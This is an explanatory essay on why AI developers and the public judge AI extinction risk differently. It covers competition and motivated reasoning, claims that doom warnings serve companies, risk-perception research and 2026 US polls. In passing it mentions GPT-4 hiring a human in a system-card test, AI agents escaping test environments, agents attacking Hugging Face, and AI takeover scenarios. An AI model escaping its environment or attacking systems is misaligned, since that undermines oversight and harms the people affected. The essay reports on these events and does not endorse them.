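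Competition also gives her a motive to believe that building is safe. Suppose she persuades herself that the risk is 2 percent when it is really 20. She would build at either figure as long as B is building, so the mistake doesn't change that decision, and it lets her worry less and probably helps her recruit. But it does change her response if someone offers an agreement under which both companies stop. If she believed the risk was 20 percent, she would sign, because stopping together is worth 100 points and building together only 88. Because she believes it is 2 percent, she values building together at almost 108 and refuses. With these numbers, she turns down the agreement whenever she believes the risk is below about 9 percent.

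All this holds only if her stopping would make little difference. If it cut the risk from 20 percent to 10, stopping alone would be worth 90 points and she should do it. Developers therefore also have a motive to believe that they are replaceable. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Elon Musk as explaining his entry into the race by saying that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Hinton told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work. That excuse is better for one engineer among thousands than for the head of a leading company, who could slow the whole field by stopping.

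### Replies to the charge

Rejecting developers' hopes because money helped produce them would repeat the genetic fallacy, since the hopes may still be justified. Russell suspected tribalism, but he spent most of his essay answering the optimists' arguments. Two of the people he answered, Steven Pinker and the technology writer Kevin Kelly, are not AI developers, so company pay explains their confidence poorly.

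Motives matter more when people ask to be taken at their word. Unlike the argument about calculators, an executive's feeling that the risk is small can't be checked, so listeners should give it less weight if he profits from it. Discounting it only returns them to what they would have thought without him, and gives them no reason to conclude that the risk is large.

Many people were hopeful about AI before there was much money in it. I. J. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he had no stake in an AI company. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, from interviews filmed between 2016 and 2019, years before ChatGPT. He predicted that AI would solve unemployment, disease and poverty, but also that it would create new problems. Sutskever already had a career at stake,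 so he is a weaker example than Good. Early hope counts against the idea that developers became hopeful because they got rich, but it is what we would expect if hopeful people are more likely to become developers.

The most serious problem for this view is that some developers are not optimistic. Evan Hubinger leads the Anthropic team that works on making AI systems act as their developers intend. According to Axios, in September 2026 he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Money may well explain why one senior employee of an AI start-up stayed in his job, but it did not make him hopeful. Ethics Unwrapped recounts that he believed there was a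 50 percent chance that AI would end life as we know it. When explaining why he carried on, he said, "in the meantime, I get to have a nice house and car".

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many people who quote odds of an AI disaster do not feel the danger they describe. They point out that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while Dario Amodei sounded calm about a 10 to 25 percent chance of disaster for civilisation. They also think his figure is too low, and compare it to a first-time builder's promise that there is at most a 20 percent chance of running into trouble. They could be right, but the argument is hard to test. If a low estimate is a sign of bias and a high one is a sign that the speaker hasn't taken in the danger, nothing developers say could count in their favour, and their actions would be better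 evidence.

A few people are calm about AI because they would not mind if it replaced humans. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. This is a disagreement about values, which changing developers' pay would not resolve. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun also found mixed motives in her off-the-record interviews with researchers at the leading companies. Some are sincerely hopeful, some think the technology is inevitable, and some want to build a worthy successor to humanity. Others want the money because they expect AI to make human work worth little, and they are afraid of ending up in a "permanent underclass" without it.

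## The view that warnings of catastrophe serve the companies

Several heads of AI companies warn that their own products could kill everyone, which is odd if profit makes developers hopeful. Some critics think the warnings are profitable too. Critics of the industry, most of them academics and journalists, argue that talk of extinction advertises AI and distracts people from the harm it already does. Investors and engineers who want AI to develop quickly agree with these critics on little else, but they argue that the warnings invite rules only the largest companies can afford to follow.

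### Danger as a sales pitch

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have made the best-known case that fear sells AI. Their book *The AI Con* describes a forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, asked everyone present for their p(doom). The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna think such numbers rest on fantasy and appeal to powerful people who like to imagine themselves as "heroes out to save humanity". Meanwhile, they say, AI harms people whom the powerful ignore. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to footage of a thief.

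In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender explained how a warning can work as an advertisement. A company that claims its system could kill us all is also claiming that the system is very powerful. She thinks pessimists and enthusiasts hold nearly the same position, since both say that AI is imminent and inevitable and disagree only about the outcome. An investor can accept their shared claims and ignore the predicted catastrophe. Andrew Ng, an AI enthusiast, mocks the same inference in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, where he writes that technology able to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot!"

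Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term *criti-hype* in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, for criticism that believes a technology's salesmen and turns their boasts into fears. LeCun (2023) recommended the essay, and the presenters of Vice's *Big Tech wants you to think AI will kill us all* interviewed Vinsel and applied his idea to AI. But Vinsel was mainly criticising other academics. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a later essay in which he complains that they study fashionable inventions hardly anyone uses yet and neglect the technologies that are hurting people now. Nobody has to plan criti-hype, because critics who are frightened by companies' boasts spread them without being paid.

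Companies can also supply the frightening stories themselves, in *system cards*, which are reports on a model's training, tests and failures. Quanta Magazine points out that companies publish these cards voluntarily, and the essay suggests that such stories may be the best advertising "money can’t buy". OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described the model hiring a human but left out the researchers' prompts and interventions. Whatever OpenAI's reason, the omission made the model look more independent than it was.

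Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls AI companies' warnings of catastrophe "doom trolling" and wants the companies to behave like makers of ordinary consumer products, who explain what their tools are good for and don't threaten anyone. Horgan (2026), in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, compares AI bosses to mobsters running a protection racket, because they offer safety from a threat they are creating.

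Warnings of catastrophe work as advertising only if people believe the claim about power and disregard the claim about danger. Investors might, since they could collect the profits while everyone shares the risk. Customers are less likely to, because a hospital choosing software to manage its records, for example, would not want a system that might harm it. Warnings also have to sell better than promises, or the companies would do better to talk about cures. Willison (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying in August that most people find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. Amodei concluded that companies should actually cure cancer, but his observation gives the critics a little support, because people who no longer believe the promises may find a warning more honest.

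There is little evidence that fear has attracted money. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion while talk of extinction was spreading. They think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it would have both attracted investors and alarmed people. They also point out that some of the warnings are about fairly modest systems that could help someone design a biological weapon, which would be a poor way to advertise AI as all-powerful.

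Hanna told KQED that the pessimists and the enthusiasts are often the same people. Her example was *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, who she said works at OpenAI. Humanity dies in one of that scenario's two endings. But Kokotajlo had left OpenAI by the time he signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024. Her point fits Anthropic's leaders much better than it fits him.

### Whether fear of the future crowds out the present

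Swoboda and colleagues report that Timnit Gebru, who founded the institute where Hanna works, regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI. Hanna and Bender make a similar complaint in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The present harms they list include deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. They write that when AI executives met President Biden in 2023, the companies made "toothless voluntary commitments" that hinted at an apocalypse and left out harms like these.

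*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the diversion might work. It begins with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new. In his account, they talk about an enormous future danger, which makes the present ones look small, and suggest that only the people who build AI can control it.

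In 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the statement on extinction and, a few seconds later, praised the voluntary rules in the United States. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives plotted this in secret. He thinks they more likely saw that the message worked and kept using it.

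The companies gain from this if they avoid laws that would cost them money now, such as a duty to test hiring software for bias. For that to happen, lawmakers must have too little time to address both present harms and future danger, they must have been likely to act on present harms otherwise, and any rules about future danger must cost the companies less than the laws they avoided. Kayser-Bril's timeline does not show whether these conditions hold. He compares von der Leyen's speech with policy documents from 2016 and 2021 that never mention societal collapse, but ChatGPT came out between the later document and the speech, so officials may have changed the subject because the technology had changed. He also remarks that the nuclear industry always played down its risks, which is surprising if frightening the public is good business, since that industry had real disasters to point to.

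Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out in steps. The first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives who favour self-regulation dominate policy debates, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. The second premise is that if it has those effects, it distracts people from present harms. They find both premises weak, the second because extra investment could pay for work on both present harms and extinction risk. They add that many academics and campaigners with nothing to sell signed the 2023 statement alongside the executives. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which gives him a stake in the answer, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

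The risk of human extinction from AI reached the political agenda. *Big bang, low bar* reports that by November 2023 people were discussing it in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. It is harder to tell whether it displaced other issues.

### What Hoes and Gilardi found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the part of the argument that concerns ordinary people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all, and assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real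 headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Reading about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If it also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the change in those ratings among people who read the extinction headlines.

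| Experiment | Participants | Capability (1 to 5) | Likelihood (1 to 10) | Impact (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | not reported | not reported |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | not reported | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

The only fall was in the May experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall was just short of the usual threshold for significance (an adjusted *p* of 0.051, when it should be below 0.05). It did not appear again in the larger June experiment. Of the rises, only the one in February was still significant after the correction. In the June experiment, participants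 in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", which goes too far. A person can rate both kinds of harm highly, but a parliamentary committee that spends a month on one has lost that month for the other. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI do make documented harms less visible. The participants were also paid volunteers from an online panel who had read five headlines once, which is little exposure compared with years of news. Hoes was more careful in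 the University of Zurich press release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

### Rules that only large firms can afford

In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen accuses the companies of wanting regulation. He borrows an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol because they thought drinking was sinful, while bootleggers supported them because they made money selling it illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are company heads who would profit if the government licensed a few approved suppliers and kept out start-ups and free software.

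Ng makes a similar charge in The Batch. He says that companies training large models have pushed governments to put heavy burdens on their competitors, including developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. He adds that alarm is an easy way to get attention and lets a company claim that its own product is the safe one. He also thinks that some people start with mild warnings, receive praise, and then become more extreme to stay consistent.

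Suppose a safety law costs every developer $50 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25 percent of that on compliance. A start-up with $40 million in revenue could not pay and would close, leaving its customers to find another supplier. The large company profits from the law if it earns more than $50 million a year from the customers it gains.

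This depends on how lawmakers write the rules. California's proposed AI safety law, SB-1047, which Ng criticises in the same letter, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from one of those, so most start-ups would have been exempt. Such a law can still hurt open-weight developers, because some duties are hard for them to meet at any size. If the law requires a company to be able to switch off a dangerous model, for example, the company cannot easily comply once thousands of people have copied it.

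Kayser-Bril thinks companies talk about extinction to escape regulation, while Ng thinks they do it to obtain regulation. Both could be true, since a company might dislike a law on discrimination and welcome an expensive licence. But the critics have to name the law in each case and work out who would pay for it. Otherwise, they could treat any position a company takes on a rule as proof of either capture or evasion.

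Andreessen invests in start-ups that such laws might burden, and Ng says openly that he strongly favours open source. Those interests don't settle whether either man is right, just as the bootleggers' profits don't show that the Baptists were wrong. Ng admits that nobody can be sure of another person's motives, and says he would rather argue about what a particular policy would do.

### Safety organisations and their donors

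Andreessen extends the charge to people paid by universities, think tanks and campaign groups to worry about AI. Ng also includes people who hope to sell advice on complying with new laws, and says that a prominent backer of SB-1047 had this conflict of interest. Critics often single out Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which relies on donors and pays him about $600,000 a year and Nate Soares about $235,000.

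Defenders reply that people who only wanted money would work for an AI company. Soares was a software engineer at Google and Microsoft before he joined the institute. Even a researcher who assesses dangerous capabilities at OpenAI can start on a salary of $310,000 to $460,000, plus shares that may be worth as much again. If someone turns down that job for a lower-paid one at a charity, that is some evidence that she believes what she says.

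The reply holds for people whom AI companies would hire. It is weaker for a campaigner or policy analyst, who might otherwise work for less pay at a university or another charity. It also addresses only individuals, while the incentive may operate on organisations. Even if every employee had taken a pay cut, donors who fear extinction would give more to the groups that shared their fear, and those groups would grow and speak for the field. The same kind of selection effect may fill AI companies with hopeful people.

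Yudkowsky says he received a gift of cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind. He also says he has changed the institute's direction twice and would not expect to lose his job if he did so again. In 2001 he told its main backer, who had been funding a rush to build advanced AI, that making such systems safe might be a problem in itself. In the early 2020s he decided that technical work would not solve that problem in time, and the institute turned to warning the public. The first change could have cost him his funding. But both times he became more worried, so we can't tell from his record how donors would react if he became less worried.

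### The cost of being believed

The usual reply to both camps is that it's bad for an industry if people think it is about to destroy the world. A government that believed this would have reason to shut the companies down. It would give up far more to prevent extinction than to prevent bias in hiring software, so extinction is among the riskiest subjects a company could use to distract lawmakers.

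The strength of this reply depends on what frightened lawmakers do. Suppose a company's warnings lead them either to pass rules that keep out small rivals, adding $100 billion to the company's value, or to halt its most advanced work, removing $400 billion. Warning them pays only if the chance of a halt is below 20 percent, the point at which the expected gain and the expected loss are both $80 billion. These numbers are invented, but a company that warns for profit has to make a bet of this kind.

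Before 2026, AI companies may have thought they could warn of extinction with little risk that anyone would act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction had not led to lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. People who find extinction absurd tend to hear the warnings as sales talk, and don't consider that a company could be harmed if the public believed them.

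In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quoted this as another attempt to "manufacture public trust" through fear. It might be, since a company that admits danger can seem more honest than its rivals. But a critic who reads even this statement as marketing should explain what a sincere warning would look like.

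By September 2026 it was easier to see how AI companies could suffer if the public believed warnings of catastrophe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the companies as "in full panic" about public dislike of AI and its data centres, and afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop their work. They were worried even before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew 142 million views on X. Within about a day and a half, Senator Chris Murphy had accused the companies of a race "to build a death machine first", and Representative Ted Lieu had renewed his call for a kill switch. Even Ted Cruz, one of the Senate's loudest advocates of beating China at AI, said that guardrails were needed. This reaction is good evidence of what companies could lose by frightening people, although the warning itself is poor evidence of what they gain, because Coxon was not speaking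 for any company.

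## The view that the public and developers weigh different things

Psychologists who study risk perception and sociologists of science tend to begin by asking what people mean when they call something risky. An engineer may mean that it kills many people in an average year. A member of the public may also be thinking about who would die, whether they had agreed to the danger, and whether anybody could stop it once it started. These researchers conclude that experts and the public are often answering different questions, so lay judgement is not a failed attempt at expert judgement. Their approach differs from explanations that blame films, money or salesmanship, which all attribute a belief about AI to something other than the evidence for it.

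Risk analysts usually measure a risk by its *expected value*, which is the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*. A 1 percent chance of five deaths and a 2 percent chance of one death add up to 0.07 expected deaths (0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1). Hansson quotes an analyst's figures for the worst reactor meltdown that experts normally consider, which would kill 50,000 people and has a yearly probability of one in 100 million for each reactor. That is 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor each year, about 2 percent of the average harm from reactor accidents. Someone who fears the meltdown more than all the smaller accidents may understand this arithmetic and still think it leaves something out.

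### Dread and the unknown

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues in Oregon studied what lay people take into account when they judge risk. They asked four groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) compares the rankings. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, members of a business club put it eighth, and fifteen professional risk assessors put it twentieth. But the professionals ranked X-rays seventh, while no lay group placed them higher than seventeenth, so lay people did not simply fear everything more.

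The professionals' rankings followed annual deaths closely, unlike the lay rankings. Ignorance of the death tolls only partly explained the difference. Both the students and the League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items because they were worried about an unusually deadly year, even though they estimated that it caused the fewest deaths in an average year.

Slovic's team then had people rate hazards on many separate scales, such as how new, how voluntary and how easy to control each one was. This approach is called *psychometric* because it uses scales to measure attitudes. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, and factor analysis, a statistical technique, showed that two underlying dimensions accounted for much of the pattern. Slovic named the first *dread*, which is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, and unfair in who gains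 and who suffers. The second, *unknown risk*, is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Reactor accidents scored high on both dimensions, and bicycles scored low on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

Slovic did not include advanced AI among his hazards, so its place on his map is an inference. An AI takeover fits nearly every item under dread, since by definition people could not reverse it, it might kill everyone, and hardly any of those at risk agreed to it. It also seems to belong near the top of the unknown scale, because nobody has seen one and even the engineers who train AI models understand only part of what happens inside them. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* attributes the widespread fear of new technologies to this kind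 of uncertainty, in which too few answers are available. A chatbot that corrects spelling, however, would score low on dread. A person could grow comfortable with the chatbot on her phone and still dread its successors, so a survey question about "AI" might pick up either feeling.

The comparison with nuclear power fails in one respect. A meltdown has a small expected death toll, but even a 1 percent chance of human extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. An expert who counted only deaths would therefore find AI more alarming than almost any other technology. Different definitions of risk cannot explain why a developer is calm unless she also thinks the probability of extinction is tiny.

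### Feelings, trust and who gains

One reason she might think so is the *affect heuristic*, the habit of judging something's risks and benefits by how one feels about it. Risky technologies tend to be useful, because people would not otherwise put up with them, yet people who see a large benefit in a technology tend to see a small risk. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues reported two experiments on this in 2000. In one, the link between high perceived benefit and low perceived risk grew stronger when participants had to answer quickly and had less time to reason. In the other, people who read that nuclear power had large benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risk, although they had learned nothing about its risk.

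A developer who watches AI halve the time her work takes may come to feel that it is safe, even if she never thinks about her shares. A translator who has lost clients to it may feel that it is dangerous. The heuristic could therefore lead developers and the public to judge the risk differently even if neither group had seen *The Terminator* or owned any stock. But it doesn't explain the views of the companies' heads well. Altman and Amodei promise enormous benefits and warn of extinction, often together, whereas people who follow the heuristic see little danger in what they expect to do them good.

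Most people cannot inspect an AI model, but they can form an opinion of those who run it. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich tested how far trust takes the place of knowledge in a study of 25 technologies and activities, also published in 2000. When people knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities in charge of it saw less risk and more benefit. Trust had no significant connection with either when people knew a lot about the hazard. *Public perception of risk* points out that people rely on others both to control a risk and to tell them how large it is, and that they trust experts less when they think those experts have a vested interest. AI companies do both and have an obvious vested interest, so their reassurances are unlikely to persuade people who distrust them, as surveys suggest many do.

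The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, thinks researchers have overstated the importance of trust in people and organisations, and finds that trust in the science matters far more. A passenger may believe that a pilot is honest and skilled and still refuse to board an experimental plane. The distinction is useful for AI because some of the most candid insiders are the least reassuring. Someone who fully believes Evan Hubinger when he says that Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling superintelligence will probably worry more.

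Expected value also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Suppose a developer and a lorry driver both put the chance of extinction at 5 percent. If things go well, the developer will be rich and the driver may be out of work. The developer could reasonably accept the gamble and the driver could reasonably refuse it, even though they agree on the odds. Money here changes what each of them would get in return for the same risk, whereas in motivated reasoning it distorts the estimate of the risk itself.

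### The deficit model

The *deficit model* is the assumption that people fear a technology because they know too little about it. If so, education should bring them round to the experts' opinion. Sociologists named the model mainly to criticize it.

Brian Wynne of Lancaster University supplied the best-known counterexample. In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and the government banned local farmers from selling their sheep. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks because scientists had advised that the soil would soon trap the caesium. Clay does this, but much of the upland soil is acidic peat, where grass keeps absorbing it. Some restrictions lasted until 2012. The scientists had also paid little attention to what the farmers told them about how hill sheep graze. The farmers knew much less about radioactivity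 than the scientists, but they had good reason to think the scientists were overconfident.

Sjöberg's earlier report, *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication* (1992), rejected the idea that people generally react to risks in an emotional, phobic way. It attributed some of the public's scepticism to disagreement among experts and to gaps in the understanding of the real risks. People who hear Hinton and LeCun contradict each other about AI have a reason for doubt that more education would not remove.

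Some fears rest on mistakes that information can correct. A person who heard that GPT-4 decided by itself to hire a human might worry less after reading the transcripts. But ignorance may just as easily explain why people are calm, since the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further, arguing that society's response to AI will depend less on the facts than on how people interpret the technology and what they stand to gain or lose from it. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe their bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. Frightened voters could likewise change the course of AI by demanding limits on it. He is probably right that forecasters who ignore these reactions will go wrong, but his argument doesn't help us decide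 whether the voters' fear is accurate.

### Doubts about the classic comparisons

Slovic based his contrast between experts and lay people on fifteen professionals and a few easily recruited groups in one town. In 2001, Rowe and Wright's *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* reviewed all nine studies that had compared the two. It found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately.

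Their main complaint was that nobody had matched the groups. Age, sex, education and culture all affect how people rate risks, and experts differ from the public in most of them. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, cite a study of the millennium bug, a fault that people feared would crash computers on 1 January 2000. In that study, 93 percent of the experts were men, compared with 63 percent of the lay people, and 88 percent were highly educated, compared with 41 percent. AI experts probably differ from the public in similar ways, so part of the gap in Pew's survey may have nothing to do with knowledge of AI.

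Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, found only one earlier study that had checked whether experts' or lay people's risk ratings were closer to the truth. They asked insurance underwriters and university students to judge the likelihood of various life-threatening events. The underwriters did a little better, but both groups overestimated in similar ways and put the events in roughly the right order.

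Thomson and her co-authors matched their groups more carefully and still found a difference. They compared 36 experienced Turkish army helicopter pilots with 28 trainees, all men from the same military academy, though the pilots were about eleven years older on average. The trainees gave significantly higher risk ratings to five of 13 kinds of incident, including lightning and collisions with birds, and the pilots' ratings were closer to the true frequencies. So expertise can improve judgement of risk, at least among people who receive a detailed report after every accident. AI developers have no such reports to learn from when they judge the risk of an AI takeover. The pilots with more flying hours also tended to choose riskier options in imagined situations, which the researchers thought might come from overconfidence.

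Sjöberg criticizes the psychometric model itself. His 2006 paper concludes that novelty carries little weight, that researchers measured dread badly, and that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (Sjöberg, 2002) proposes some missing factors, including the feeling that a technology tampers with nature. Slovic's factors are good at predicting which hazards a group will rate highest on average, but predicting averages does not explain why one person fears nuclear power and another doesn't. The gap between the public and developers is also a difference between people's views of a single hazard. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) defends the older model on this point, reporting that two factors, catastrophic potential and exposure to the hazard, explain differences between individuals better than critics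 had supposed.

In his most suggestive finding for AI, Sjöberg reports that experts see about as much risk as the public does, and for the same reasons, except when they have to manage the risk themselves, in which case they rate it drastically lower. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) describes a study in which specialists in nuclear waste and radiation rated every hazard of nuclear technology as low. But they rated radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, as high as the public did, although they understood radiation equally well in both cases. They may have known about safeguards at nuclear plants that the public had not heard of, or people may find it hard to regard their own work as dangerous. Either way, one would expect developers to be much calmer about AI than academics who study it from outside, though the company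 heads who warn of extinction are again an exception.

### What podcast guests disagree about

If people disagree about AI because they value different things, their values should come up when they argue. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for these values in nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The episodes are interviews with scientists, founders and writers, and often last two or three hours.

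That is far too much talk for three people to analyse by hand, so they used language models. DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude worked separately at each step, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their results and made the final decision. The models first summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks. They then broke the summaries into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises, and sorted the premises into five types. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones.

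The models next paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. For each pair, they checked whether one person could hold both conclusions. For the 82 percent of pairs where this was not possible, they identified the claims that clashed and the *root* disagreements, those that would remain even if the two sides settled all the others.

One pair is LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent machine indefinitely. The models identified seven disagreements between them, which stem from three underlying ones. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a rogue one, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies is evidence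 about a disaster that allows no second chance.

The table shows the results for existential risk. The shares are averages over the pairs, the examples are invented, and the figures for definitions are what remains after subtracting the other four types.

| Type of claim | Example | Share of premises (%) | Share of root disagreements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Competition makes companies careless | 28.6 | 40.1 |
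| Forecast | AI will outdo people at research by 2035 | 10.7 | 25.7 |
| Present or past fact | Some AI agents have escaped test environments | 38.6 | 19.0 |
| Value | No company may gamble with everyone's lives | 16.6 | 11.1 |
| Definition | A system without feelings has no goals | 5.5 | 4.1 |

Causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements, and values about a ninth. Some of the disagreements over values were not moral, because the models' category of values included standards of evidence, such as Marc Andreessen's premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The guests also disagreed over facts about half as often as expected from the number of factual premises. These results count against the deficit model, at least among well-informed people, and against the idea that optimists and pessimists want different things.

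Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models might have missed some. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models did recover unstated premises, and that 42.5 percent of the value premises they found were unstated. They add that a separate project, in which optimists and pessimists argued for months, also traced the disagreement to forecasts and causes. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But the students compared the arguments with summaries written by the models, and they did not check the later step of sorting disagreements into types, on which the percentages depend.

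Values matter more in some other debates about AI. About a third of the disagreements over whether AI companions are good for people were about values. That was higher than the share of premises that were about values, but the researchers had too few arguments to rule out chance as the reason. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate many jobs, but differed partly over whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent help for those it harms. This is the lorry driver's question, and it came up in a debate where the losers were easy to identify.

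Fridman's guests are a poor substitute for the public because he chooses them, largely for their expertise or fame. People who build AI, invest in it or write books about it are used to arguing over mechanisms and dates. Members of the public might care more about who gave the companies permission. The study is therefore evidence against a clash of values among experts, but it leaves open whether there is one between experts and the public.

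It also tests only arguments, and Koçak and her co-authors make no claim about why anyone holds a given opinion. Two guests may forecast different things because they trust different people, or because one enjoys using AI and the other doesn't. Either way, the models would record a disagreement about forecasts.

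## How far apart the public and developers are

Pollsters surveyed national samples of Americans about AI several times in September and October 2026. The large surveys of AI researchers date from 2023 and 2024, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Any comparison is therefore between the public's current views and researchers' views from about two years earlier.

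### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk "significant" and 26 percent called it moderate. The total is 63 percent, which the newspaper rounds up to about two-thirds. The Blaze wrote that more than half of Americans believe AI "could wipe out humanity". This is accurate, but "could" includes people who put the chance at only 1 percent.

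*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) exaggerated the same result further. Public First had asked about risk rather than fear, and the majority in the title includes people who answered "moderate". Without them, the total is 37 percent.

Quinnipiac University asked about concern instead. Its 73 percent consists of 38 percent who were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked people to rate the risk of several things the growth of AI might lead to. The Pulse of NH reports that a third saw a high risk of human extinction.

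| Poll (2026) | What it asked about | Strongest answer (%) | Wider counts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | Risk of advanced AI destroying humanity | "Almost certain": 17 | 37 with "significant", 63 with "moderate" |
| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | "Very concerned": 38 | 73 with "somewhat concerned" |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, 9–13 October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | "High risk": 33 | not reported |

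A newspaper could truthfully report any number in this table from 17 to 73 percent. But similar shares of people were very concerned (38 percent), saw at least a significant risk (37 percent) or saw a high risk (33 percent). Some of this similarity may be chance, since the questions and samples differed. It still suggests that about a third of Americans regard AI as a serious danger to human survival, and that headlines vary mainly because editors differ in how they count the people in the middle.

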